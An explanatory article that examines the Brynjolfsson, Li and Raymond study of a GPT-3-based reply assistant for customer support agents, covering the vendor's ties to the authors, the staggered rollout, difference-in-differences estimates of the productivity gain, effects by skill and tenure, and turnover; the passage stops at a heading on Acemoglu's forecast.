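# Generative AI at Work: the Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond study of customer support agents

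## The workplace, the assistant and the rollout

*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of MIT, is an economic study of a software assistant that suggested replies to customer support workers while they chatted with customers. In the study, workers with access to the assistant resolved 15 percent more customer issues per hour on average. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Such a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and can then write text of its own.

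The study first appeared in April 2023 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. The final version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), came out in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Two sets of headline figures therefore circulate: 5,179 agents and a 14 percent gain in the working paper, and 5,172 agents and 15 percent in the article. The chats date from September 2019 to June 2021, so the data end more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

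### The company and the job

The employer is a Fortune 500 company that sells business process software to small and medium-sized businesses in the United States. The agents in the study answered technical questions from small-business owners. Half of all conversations were about payroll, taxes or account access, and the rest were about rarer problems, such as withholding child support from an employee's wages. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

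Some agents worked for the company directly and others for four outsourcing firms. About 89 percent of them were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The job was much the same everywhere, and each chat went to whichever agent was available, without screening. This helps the study because managers had little room to steer easy customers to agents who had the assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year, which costs US employers $10,000 to $20,000 per agent. At this company, an agent with more than six months on the job counted as "very experienced", and one in the first two months was still in training. Managers gave each agent a weekly feedback session. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour or the share of problems solved, so they had a financial reason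 to use anything that made them faster. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay, but the researchers had no individual pay records to check this.

The text of the study does not name the company, but the online appendix of November 2024 reproduces a prompt that the researchers gave Google's Gemini model to sort the chats by topic. The prompt describes a customer "who has reached out to the Intuit customer support team". Intuit makes the QuickBooks accounting software.

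### The vendor and its ties to the study

The company that built the assistant also goes unnamed, but the evidence points to Cresta, a San Francisco firm that sells AI tools to contact centres. Cresta's press release *AI Pioneer Ping Wu Joins as Vice President of Engineering and Product* (August 2021) lists Intuit as a customer, as does Greylock, an investor in Cresta. According to the episode notes for Metacast's *Tim Shi* (2025), a podcast interview with a Cresta co-founder, the company's work features in the NBER study. Cresta's own marketing is less explicit about the connection. Its *what is real time agent assist and how does it work* cites the journal article as an example of "robust academic research", then presents Cresta's customers as a separate source of evidence.

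Brynjolfsson had a connection to the firm. Cresta (2021) announced on April 21, 2021 that he was joining its Strategic Advisory Board, during the period the data cover and two years before the working paper. The announcement does not give the terms of the role. A note in the NBER version of the study says that at least one author disclosed further ties that might be relevant to the work. In the same note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank Cresta co-founders Zayd Enam and Sebastian Thrun for comments, and say that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, funded the work.

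If Cresta was the vendor, one of the three authors took an advisory role at the company whose product the study evaluates. That connection matters because the vendor supplied part of the data, and the account of how managers scheduled the rollout relies on interviews with the vendor's employees. The connection does not make the estimates wrong.

### How the assistant worked

The vendor started with GPT-3, which had already learned general English from a very large body of text. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a large set of past conversations between customers and agents. Labels recorded how each conversation turned out, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. With these labels, the model could learn which ways of talking were associated with better results, rather than just imitating the average agent.

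The vendor also gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Much of what good agents do, such as knowing when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer, is hard to write down as a rule. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, which keeps them from spending time on the wrong problem. A model trained on many of their chats can pick up such habits without anyone having to describe them.

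A further round of training favoured replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents, and discouraged unprofessional language. The researchers compare this step to OpenAI's method of having people rank a model's alternative answers and then training the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. They expected the extra training to reduce false or inappropriate suggestions as well.

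The assistant followed each chat in real time and suggested replies and links to the company's internal technical documents. In the study's sample exchange, a customer called Alex describes his problem, and the agent's screen then shows two suggested replies that greet him and set expectations for the chat. The model had learned to associate phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" with good outcomes. A separate suggestion links to a page of the company's documentation, which has the technical content.

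Only the agent sees the suggestions, and can send, edit or ignore them. Cresta describes its own product similarly in *Action Directed GPT-2*, where the suggestions are complete replies that agents send directly or after light editing.

The assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data, and the agent replied without help. Even when the system was running normally, agents with access saw no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of their chats. The study's main estimates therefore measure the effect of having the assistant available, averaged over chats where it helped, where the agent ignored it and where it made no suggestions. The vendor updated the model with new data at most once a month, so agents who joined later started on a newer version.

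### The rollout

In August 2020 the company ran a pilot with about 50 agents and gave the assistant to a random half of them. The main rollout followed, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. It was staggered, with agents receiving the assistant on different dates, and the reasons for the delays are central to the study.

Training and cost limited the rollout. Every agent had to attend a three-hour online session before getting access, and only two of the vendor's employees taught these sessions. Both had other full-time duties, kept the groups small, and had to schedule around the time zones of a workforce spread over several countries. Generative AI was also expensive and largely untested in 2020, so the company's contract capped the number of agents who could have the assistant. Once the company reached the cap, it gave new agents access only when they replaced agents who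 had left.

Managers in each office chose who went to which session. According to the vendor's employees, managers tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customer service would not suffer. The average share of a team's active agents who had access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent in January 2021. For several months, some agents had the assistant while others with the same manager and the same kind of customers did not.

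The rollout was useful to researchers, but it was not an experiment because managers chose which agents received the assistant. Those agents were already more productive, resolving 2.0 issues per hour before they had the assistant, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. Simply comparing the two groups would count this existing difference as part of the assistant's effect.

### The outcome measures

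The main measure is resolutions per hour, the number of customer issues an agent successfully resolves per hour. It combines how many chats an agent gets through with how many of them end in a solution. An agent who handles 2.5 chats an hour and solves 80 percent of them has 2.0 resolutions per hour. (The online appendix describes dividing one quantity by the other, but the averages in the study fit multiplication.)

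Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report the following measures separately:

- Average handle time is the average number of minutes an agent takes to finish a chat.
- Chats per hour is the number of chats an agent handles in an hour. An agent who took 41-minute chats one at a time would finish about 1.5 an hour. The average was about 2.6, because agents often had more than one chat open.
- Resolution rate is the share of an agent's chats in which the customer's problem is solved.
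- Net promoter score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. The company surveyed customers at random after chats, and not all of them answered.

The company inferred the resolution rate with an algorithm that used the text of the chat and whether and how the customer interacted with the company afterwards. The rate is available only as a monthly score for each agent, so the main analysis uses monthly data rather than single chats.

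### Difference-in-differences

The study uses difference-in-differences to separate the assistant's effect from the advantage the chosen agents already had. This method compares the change in outcomes among agents who received the assistant with the change over the same period among agents who had not received it.

Here is an invented example with two agents. Ana receives the assistant in December and Ben does not.

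| Invented figures | November | January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, resolutions per hour | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Ben, resolutions per hour | 1.6 | 1.8 | +0.2 |

In January Ana is 0.7 resolutions per hour ahead of Ben, but she was already 0.4 ahead before she had the assistant. Her improvement of 0.5 also overstates the assistant's effect. Ben improved by 0.2 without it, perhaps because January's customers had simpler questions. Subtracting Ben's change from Ana's leaves an estimated effect of 0.3 resolutions per hour.

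The study makes this comparison across thousands of agent-months with one regression equation:

y_it = δ_t + α_i + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

The subscript i stands for an agent and t for a month. The terms are:

- y_it is the outcome, such as the resolutions per hour of agent i in month t.
- δ_t is a separate constant for each month. It absorbs whatever affects everyone at once, such as tax season. In the example it is the 0.2 by which Ben improved.
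- α_i is a separate constant for each agent. It absorbs stable differences between people, like Ana's lead of 0.4.
- AI_it equals one if agent i has the assistant in month t and zero otherwise. Its coefficient β is the estimated effect of access.
- X_it records how many months the agent has been in the job, and γ is the set of adjustments for it. New agents improve quickly with or without software. If Ana were in her second month and Ben in his tenth, part of her gain would be ordinary learning.
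- ε_it is whatever remains unexplained.

Economists call constants like δ_t and α_i fixed effects.

The method assumes that, without the assistant, the agents who received it would have followed the same trend as the others, and nobody can test this fully. Fixed effects remove a steady advantage, but they would not help if managers had picked people who were just about to improve. Because the rollout was staggered, the equation also compares agents who get the assistant later with agents who already have it, which can bias β if the effect grows with practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also apply several newer estimators designed for staggered rollouts.

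### Who is in the data

The full data set covers 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats, but far fewer agents ever had the assistant.

| | Never had access | Before access | With access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3,517 | 1,340 | 1,636 |
| Chats | 944,848 | 881,101 | 1,180,446 |
| Share of agents in the US | 15% | 8% | 7% |
| Average chats per month | 83 | 147 | 188 |

The last two columns overlap, since most agents who received the assistant appear in both. Subtracting the 3,517 agents who never had access from the total leaves 1,655 who had it at some point. At least 315 of these have no months on record from before they received the assistant, and many of them were presumably new hires who took over a vacant place. Such agents add little to the main estimate directly, because their work with the assistant can't be compared with their own earlier work.

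The sample shrinks again for the headline result, which measures resolutions per hour. Handle times exist for every agent, but the outsourcing firms did not consistently record whether agents solved the customer's problem. The main regression covers 12,295 agent-months. An appendix table that re-estimates the effect using the date each agent's team first received the assistant gives the number of agents as 2,163. The headline result therefore comes from about 42 percent of the agents in the data, and the rest are missing mostly because their employers did not keep complete records.

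## The average gain in output and how firm it is

Access to the assistant raised an agent's output by about 0.30 resolutions per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues start from a simpler comparison that gives a gain of 0.47, and the estimate shrinks as they add controls.

| Controls for | Gain in resolutions per hour | Standard error | Gain as a share of 1.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month and location | 0.469 | 0.033 | 24% |
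| Month, location and agent | 0.371 | 0.032 | 19% |
| Month, location, agent and months in the job | 0.301 | 0.033 | 15% |

The last column divides each gain by 1.97, the average resolutions per hour of agents before they received the assistant.

The regression in the first row includes a term for whether an agent ever received the assistant, so it accounts for the possibility that those agents were better on average. It does not account for changes in the group's membership. Turnover was high, and if weaker agents tended to leave before receiving the assistant, the data from months with it would cover a stronger group than the data from earlier months. Adding agent fixed effects removes this difference and lowers the estimate to 0.371.

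The last row also controls for ordinary learning on the job, which lowers the estimate to 0.301. Together, the controls reduce the original estimate by more than a third, which is a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons of AI tools.

The standard error of 0.033 measures how far chance alone is likely to move the estimate. It implies a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.37, or 12 to 19 percent. The researchers cluster the standard error by agent, which allows for one agent's results being related from month to month. Agents in the same office may also have good and bad months together. Clustering by location allows for this and raises the standard error to 0.050, which widens the interval to between 10 and 20 percent.

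In the November 2023 revision of the working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues clustered standard errors by location. They later clustered by agent because the company gave out access to the AI tool person by person. That is a fair reason, but quoting the wider interval is more cautious.

### Why the gain appears as both 14 and 15 percent

The working paper's 14 percent spread early through summaries such as NBER's *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI* (2023). It rests on the same estimate as the 15 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in the journal article. The 2023 revision also has a gain of 0.301, from 12,328 agent-months instead of the later 12,295. What changed is the number the researchers divide it by:

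- The working paper uses 2.174, the average of all the agent-months in the regression. Dividing 0.301 by 2.174 gives 13.8 percent. The equivalent average in the later sample is 2.176, which also gives 13.8 percent.
- The later text uses 1.97, the average before access. Dividing 0.301 by 1.97 gives 15.3 percent. (The researchers print 15.2 percent, apparently because they round the gain to 0.30 first.)

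The later choice is better because the whole-sample average includes months when agents already had the assistant. The gain in those months raises the baseline it is compared with.

The 2023 revision also estimates the proportional change directly, using a regression on the natural logarithm of resolutions per hour. Because the outcome is in logarithms, the coefficient of 0.138 means an increase of 14.8 percent rather than another 13.8 percent. The two headline figures therefore differ because of arithmetic, not because of new data or a better assistant.

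### Where the gain comes from

Brynjolfsson and colleagues run the same regression on each part of an agent's performance. The intervals below follow from their standard errors.

| Measure | Baseline average | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average handle time | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes | −4.5 to −3.0 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 | +0.30 to +0.43 |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 points | −0.4 to +3.0 |
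| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.1 points | −1.1 to +0.9 |

With the assistant, chats became about 9 percent shorter, but agents handled about 15 percent more of them per hour. Shorter chats alone would account for a rise of 9 or 10 percent, so the rest must come from agents having more chats open at once. The average number open at any time, which is chats per hour multiplied by the length of a chat, rose from about 1.7 to about 1.8. The researchers likewise conclude that the assistant helped agents multitask as well as finish each chat sooner.

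Nearly all of the gain in resolutions per hour is extra volume. If an agent takes on 0.37 more chats an hour and solves the usual 82 percent of them, that makes 0.30 more resolutions. (The match is only approximate, because chat counts exist for more agents than resolution records do.)

Average quality held steady as agents worked faster, and the resolution rate shows no sign that they closed chats before solving the problem. The rate rose by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, though the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 3. The increase was weakly significant, at the 10 percent level, in the working paper and is not significant in the later version. Surveyed customers were about as willing to recommend their agent as before. These are averages over all agents, and quality declined slightly among the most skilled.

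The resolution rate is also a less reliable measure than handle time, because the company's algorithm infers the monthly score partly from the text of the chats, which the assistant changed. A chat with more reassuring phrases might score better even if the customer's problem remained. The researchers compared a language model's ratings of English fluency and chat topic with those of human reviewers, but they describe no such check for the resolution score. This matters little for the main estimate, since the resolution rate barely changed and the gain comes from volume.

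### Selection by managers

Agent fixed effects control for the higher output that the agents chosen to use the assistant already had (2.0 resolutions per hour against 1.7). The estimate would still be wrong if managers chose agents for reasons related to how their output was about to change. It would be too high if managers favoured fast learners, who would have improved anyway, and too low if they chose agents straight after an unusually good month, because output would tend to fall back afterwards.

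Brynjolfsson and colleagues run an event study, estimating the effect for each month from ten months before an agent received the assistant to five months after. In the plot that NBER describes, the estimates stay close to zero before access, which suggests that the chosen agents were not already pulling ahead of the others. The estimates then jump to about 0.3 on adoption and reach about 0.6 three months later. A manager could still have spotted an improvement just before it appeared in the data, but this would have to have happened often to produce such a large jump.

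A manager could send a particularly strong or weak agent to training first, so the researchers also use the date when the first agent on a team received access as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in access that should affect output only through the assistant. Everyone on the team shares that date, so it does not distinguish the agents the manager preferred from the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that selection by managers is less of a concern for when a whole team began. Training schedules and time zones meant that some teams started sooner than others.

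The researchers first estimate that once a team has started, each member is on average 31 percentage points more likely to have access. They then estimate how output changed across the whole team, including members who were still waiting, and scale that change up to the effect of access itself. In a hypothetical case, if starting raised a team's average output by 0.1 resolutions per hour and gave a third of its members access, the effect for each agent with access would be 0.3 resolutions per hour.

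The result is a gain of 0.55 resolutions per hour, or 28 percent of 1.97, with a standard error of 0.094. If managers' choices had inflated the main estimate, this one should have been smaller. Chats are 3.6 minutes shorter and agents handle 0.41 more of them per hour, both close to the main results. The resolution rate rises much more than in the main results, by 7.4 percentage points instead of 1.3.

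It is not clear why the resolution rate should rise so much more here. A team's start gave only about a third of its members access, so the estimate would roughly triple the effect of any unrelated change that came at the same time. A rise of a little over two points in a team's resolution rate, perhaps from new coaching or a change in the scoring algorithm, would be enough to produce the 7.4. The standard error is probably also too small, because the researchers cluster by agent although the whole team shares a start date. They also lack team records for some agents and put all of these into a single "missing" team. The 0.55 is more useful as a sign that selection did not inflate the headline estimate than as a measure of the effect's size.

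### The pilot

The randomised pilot of August 2020 could have settled the question of selection, but the researchers did not analyse it separately in 2023 because it was so small. They do so in the later version, though they have no record of which agents were in the control group, which is a serious gap. They can identify the 22 agents who received the assistant, since nobody else had it that month, and they compare them with all the agents who did not yet have it.

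Comparing the pilot agents who got the assistant with the wider workforce is not a randomised comparison. The assistant was assigned at random within the pilot group, but the company may have picked the 50 participants for their ability or enthusiasm, so the wider workforce cannot replace the pilot's missing control group. The pilot in effect provides another difference-in-differences estimate, with very few people in the treated group.

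The gain is 0.20 resolutions per hour, or about 10 percent of this sample's average of 1.96. With a standard error of 0.085, the confidence interval is roughly 2 to 19 percent, so the result is consistent with the headline estimate but is only weak evidence for it. Chats were 3.7 minutes shorter, as in the main results, but the increase in chats per hour was only 0.11 and could be due to chance. With 22 agents, and resolution records missing for part of the workforce, it isn't surprising that the changes in the separate measures don't quite match the overall gain.

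### Counting chats instead of agents

The main regression gives every agent-month the same weight, so a part-timer with 20 chats counts as much as a full-timer with 200. The researchers chose this because they wanted to measure the effect on an individual worker's productivity. A company might care more about total output, in which case it makes sense to give busier agents more weight.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues weight each agent-month by its number of chats, the gain falls to 0.25 resolutions per hour. That is about 10 percent of the weighted average of 2.46. This average includes months with the assistant, so the figure to compare it with is the working paper's 13.8 percent, and not the article's 15. Handle time falls by 3.1 minutes and chats per hour rise by 0.30, both a little less than before. The resolution rate goes up by a negligible 0.3 points. (The result for net promoter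 score is identical to the unweighted one down to the last digit, so the researchers probably did not reweight it.)

Agents who handled many chats evidently gained less than those who handled few. A forecast of the extra output of a whole support centre should therefore start somewhat below the headline figure.

### Five estimators for a staggered rollout

Economists call the regression behind the headline estimate two-way fixed effects because it includes a constant for each agent and each month. A made-up example shows how misleading its comparisons between new and existing users can be.

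Suppose the assistant adds 0.3 resolutions per hour in an agent's first month and 0.5 from the second month on. Carla receives it in January and Dan in February, and nothing else changes. Between January and February, Dan's output rises by 0.3, and Carla's rises by 0.2 as she gets used to the tool. Subtracting Carla's change from Dan's gives an estimated effect of only 0.1, even though the assistant adds at least 0.3 for each of them.

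The regression averages comparisons like this one with sound ones, such as Dan against someone who never had the assistant. Thousands of agents in the study never had it, which limits the bias. But the event study suggests that the gain grew after the first month, and if so, the headline estimate is probably too low.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues supplement the ordinary regression with four estimators that avoid comparing new users with existing ones. One such method, by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, uses only observations without the AI tool to predict how each agent would have done without it, then subtracts that prediction from the actual result. The percentages below again use 1.97 as the base.

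| Estimator | Gain in resolutions per hour | 95% confidence interval | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 11% |
| Ordinary two-way fixed effects | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 | 15% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 25% |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.71 | 26% |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 | 29% |

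All five estimates are positive, and none of their intervals is close to zero. But the estimates differ more than the researchers suggest when they call them similar. The highest is more than two and a half times the lowest, and the intervals for the Callaway and Borusyak methods lie entirely above the one for the ordinary regression. In the first working paper, from April 2023 and available online as *IA generative*, the researchers wrote that most of the alternatives gave "slightly larger effects". They still called the effects larger in a draft from early November 2024, but in the text dated 18 November they described the results only as similar.

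Much of the spread in the estimates may be because the effect grew over time. The original de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille estimator measures the effect when people start using something, before they have had time to get better at it. The other three alternatives also include later months, when the gain in the event study is close to 0.6. If so, the assistant raised output by perhaps 11 to 15 percent at first and by 25 percent or more once agents were used to it.

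The later months, however, include only agents who received the assistant early and stayed in the job, and with turnover this high they may be an unusual group. All five methods also assume that, without the assistant, the agents chosen to receive it would have followed the same trend as the rest. The headline estimate of 15 percent is one of the lower ones in the table, and the estimate varies across methods by much more than its standard error suggests.

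## Which agents gained, what they learned and whether they stayed

Agents gained an average of 0.30 resolutions per hour, but the gain varied widely with skill. The least skilled agents gained 0.53 and the most skilled gained 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure agents' skill by their performance before they received the assistant. For each month, they rank agents against others at the same employer on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. They then average the ranks over three months and divide the agents into five equal groups, or skill quintiles. In a separate regression, they group agents by how long they had been in the job when they received the assistant.

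| Agents at the time of access | Gain in resolutions per hour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest skill quintile | 0.527 | 0.43 to 0.62 |
| Second | 0.315 | 0.21 to 0.42 |
| Third | 0.302 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Fourth | 0.261 | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| Highest skill quintile | 0.015 | −0.11 to 0.14 |
| Less than 1 month in the job | 0.707 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| 1–2 months | 0.388 | 0.31 to 0.47 |
| 3–6 months | 0.361 | 0.23 to 0.49 |
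| 7–12 months | 0.337 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| More than 12 months | 0.028 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

Gains differed mostly at the two ends of the skill and tenure ranges. The three middle skill quintiles gained about the same amount, and gains were also similar among agents with one to twelve months in the job.

The 0.707 estimate for the newest agents is probably too high. The equation for the tenure regression has no term for months in the job, so the estimate includes some ordinary learning as well as the assistant's effect. According to the note under the chart, the researchers did control for this, but neither the equation nor the table shows that control. Agents who received the assistant in their first month also have almost no earlier record to compare with.

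### The 34 percent figure

The abstract of the November 2023 revision gives a 34 percent improvement for "novice and low-skilled workers", but that estimate covers only the lowest skill quintile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the natural logarithm of resolutions per hour rose by 0.29 for this group, or 34 percent. For agents in their first month, it rose by 0.38, or 46 percent.

In the later text, the gain for the same quintile is 36 percent of its output before access, which implies that the weakest agents had been resolving about 1.5 issues per hour. The introduction to the November 2024 manuscript also mentions a 30 percent gain for less skilled and less experienced agents, but it is unclear which estimate this comes from. The 36 percent is the best figure to compare with the 15 percent average, which is also measured against output before access.

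### Top agents and mean reversion

Agents in the highest skill quintile handled slightly more chats per hour with the assistant, but their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell by small, statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant's suggestions distracted these agents, or that accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one. Worse chats from top agents could eventually make the assistant worse, since it learns from them. The researchers found no sign of that during the study. Agents who started on a newer version of the assistant gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had.

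Luck could explain part of the difference in gains between weak and strong agents. Some agents in the lowest quintile were probably average performers who'd had a bad few months, and their output would have recovered without the assistant. Some in the highest quintile had probably been lucky, and their output would have fallen. This mean reversion would make the assistant look more helpful to weak agents, and less helpful to strong ones, than it was.

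The researchers respond with a chart of average output before and after access, with agents split into three skill groups. They argue that if mean reversion explained the results, the top group's output should fall while the bottom group catches up. Instead, output rises in all three groups. That makes a large fall at the top unlikely. But the chart shows raw output, which also rises as agents gain experience and weaker ones leave, and this could hide some mean reversion. A more convincing test would have applied the same ranking to agents who never had the assistant and checked whether their weakest fifth recovered too.

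The results by tenure are better evidence, because a few months of luck do not affect how long someone has been in the job. Agents with more than a year's experience also gained almost nothing in output, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

### Faster progress for new agents

New agents started out resolving about 1.8 issues per hour, with or without the assistant. Without it, they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Agents who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months and passed 3 after five months.

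These averages compare different people working at different times, and the averages for later months include only agents who stayed. Agents who received the assistant in their fifth month provide a more useful comparison. They had been improving as slowly as agents who never got it, and they improved faster once they had access. The researchers avoid calling any of this a "learning curve" because agents may only have been following the assistant's suggestions.

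### Did the assistant spread top performers' habits?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue from several kinds of evidence that the assistant passed on the habits of top performers, whose chats had extra weight in its training. This would explain why the best agents gained so little, since they already worked that way.

Adherence is the share of suggestions that an agent copies or closely follows, and it averaged 38 percent. The fifth of agents with the lowest adherence in their first month gained 0.21 resolutions per hour, and the fifth with the highest gained 0.43. The researchers describe these gains as 10 percent and close to 25 percent, but dividing by the usual baseline of 1.97 gives 11 and 22 percent.

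Agents decided for themselves how many suggestions to follow, so those with high adherence may have gained more for other reasons. The least adherent third, who began by following fewer than 20 percent of suggestions, increased their adherence by more than half within five months, presumably because they had come to find the suggestions useful. But the most skilled agents also increased their adherence, at the same pace as everyone else, without any clear gain in output. Suggestions probably help only when they are better than what the agent would have written.

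The researchers also compare the text of agents' chats. A language model turns each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and the similarity between two lists runs from 0 to 1. The average similarity between high- and low-skill agents was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. The researchers consider this increase substantial, because a high-skill agent's own chats from before and after access had a similarity of only 0.67. Low-skill agents changed their writing more than high-skill agents did, as one would expect if they were adopting the better agents' habits.

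But agents who copy from the same tool will sound more alike wherever its suggestions come from. The skill groups are also not quite comparable. The researchers re-rank agents without the assistant every month, but keep agents who have it in the group they were in when they received it. Some of those labels would be out of date months later, which could make the two skill groups look more similar.

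The English in agents' messages also improved. The researchers had Google's Gemini model rate it from 1 to 5 for how much it sounded like a native speaker of American English. The score was already high and rose by 0.25 overall, with increases of 0.25 for agents in the Philippines and 0.16 for those in the United States. Some of the rated text came from the assistant, so the scores don't show that agents' own English got better. The increase is also weak evidence that top performers' habits were spreading, because GPT-3 could write fluent English before the vendor trained it on any customer chats.

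### The largest time savings were on moderately rare problems

The assistant also gave agents information they might not have had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted chats by how common their topics were and estimated how much the assistant shortened them.

| Topics | Reduction in chat length |
|---|---|
| Most common (50% of chats) | 10.7% |
| Next 25% | 11.5% |
| Next 15% | 13.6% |
| Rarest 10% | 11.8% |

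The assistant had the most training data on common problems, but even new agents could solve those, such as password resets, without much help. On the rarest problems it had little data and sometimes made no suggestion. The largest savings were on problems in between, where the assistant had enough training examples and many agents lacked experience. But the differences are modest, and the drop from 13.6 to 11.8 percent could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points.

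A second, clearer comparison is by how often each agent had seen a topic, controlling for how common the topic was overall. The assistant shortened chats by 14.2 percent on the topics an agent had seen least and by 10.0 percent on those the agent had seen most. The researchers conclude that an AI system helps most where it supplies knowledge the worker lacks, which may not be where the system performs best. A company could therefore misjudge such a tool's value by testing it without the workers who would use it.

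### Did agents learn anything lasting?

If agents had learned from the assistant, they should have stayed faster when it stopped working. The researchers tested this by comparing chat lengths during large software outages with chat lengths before agents had access. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system during a test, and almost all chats went without suggestions. The researchers could not tell whether agents solved customers' problems during outages, because resolution rates were available only by month.

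When the assistant was working, chats were about 4 minutes shorter from the first week of access. During outages, chats showed no clear improvement in the first six weeks, but in the next five they were 4 to 9 minutes shorter than before access. Agents who had followed many suggestions early on became faster during outages, while those who had followed few showed no steady improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learned by trying out suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

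This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The sample sizes imply that at most about 37,000 of the 1.2 million chats with access took place during outages, and the estimates vary widely from week to week. In the last week in the table, the twelfth after the week agents gained access, the reduction was only 2.0 minutes and could easily be due to chance. Some of these chats may also have included suggestions, because outages did not affect every agent.

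A more serious problem is that, in the outage regressions, chats were apparently already getting shorter before agents had the assistant. Chats were 2.1 minutes longer ten weeks before access than in the last week before it, and 3.4 minutes longer for agents who went on to follow the most suggestions. Some of the later improvement may be the same trend continuing.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether workers retained knowledge after using ChatGPT. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempted data science tasks outside their usual skills. One group had ChatGPT, and the other had public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. When both groups later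 answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The consultants spent three hours on two unfamiliar tasks, while the support agents spent months doing their own job and could see how each customer reacted. Wiles and colleagues tested technical knowledge, whereas the outage analysis measured speed. The control group in the Wiles trial was also learning from other sources, so ChatGPT users may still have learned something. Still, the trial is a good reason not to assume that people who perform better with AI have learned to do the work themselves.

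### Customers' tone and requests for a manager

Customers wrote more positively to agents who had the assistant. The average score of their messages, rated automatically from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Agents' own tone hardly changed, since it was already very positive. The net promoter score did not improve, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at Alibaba, found higher customer ratings. Customers may respond politely to reassuring messages without becoming more likely to recommend the agent.

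The share of chats in which a customer asked for a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a fall of almost 25 percent from a baseline of about 6 percent, but 0.9 points is only 15 percent of 6. The average in their table is 3.8 percent, which would make the fall 23 percent. They may instead have been referring to the later months, because requests declined gradually after access. The 0.9-point fall is safer to quote than the percentage.

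### Did agents stay longer?

Agents with the assistant were 8.7 percentage points less likely to leave in a given month. The estimated reduction was about 10 points for those with less than six months in the job, and a statistically insignificant 3 points for those with more than a year. The most skilled agents were 5 points less likely to leave, although their output hardly increased.

The researchers advise more caution with the turnover result than with their main results. An agent leaves only once, so the regression cannot include agent fixed effects. If managers gave the assistant to people who seemed likely to stay, the estimated drop in turnover would be too large. The estimate also does not separate resignations from dismissals. If the company dismissed fewer weak agents because they were now meeting their targets, lower turnover would not mean that people liked the job more.

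The comparison group is also a problem. The researchers leave out all the months before access for agents who eventually received the assistant, since those agents by definition had not left yet. This makes turnover without the assistant look too high. Suppose 100 agents start without it, ten leave in the first month, and 45 of the remaining 90 then receive it. The true departure rate without the assistant is 10 percent, but leaving out the first month of those 45 agents turns this into ten departures among 55 people, or 18 percent. The assistant would appear to reduce turnover by 8 points even if it did nothing.

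This choice could have a large effect. Judging from the average chat counts, the researchers left out roughly 6,000 agent-months and kept about 11,000 for agents who never had access. Including the omitted months would lower the comparison group's raw departure rate by about a third. The bias in the final estimate may be smaller, because the regression compares agents with the same experience in the same month.

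The turnover data are also odd. The average departure rate is 28.8 percent a month, which would replace nearly the whole workforce within a year. That is also the rate you get if each of the sample's 5,153 agents left once during its 17,902 agent-months. The researchers may have counted everyone's last month in the data as a departure, even if they were still working when the data ended. The study is therefore weak evidence that the assistant made agents stay longer.

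## How the estimate is used and what later evidence shows

Early evidence on generative AI came mostly from short tests. Peng and colleagues had software engineers write a web server and found that those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished about twice as fast. Noy and Zhang gave people professional writing tasks in an online experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead followed thousands of agents doing their ordinary paid work for many months and counted the customer problems they solved. Few studies in 2023 did both, and economists have since relied on the estimate when they need a figure for the technology's effect at work.

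### Acemoglu's forecast

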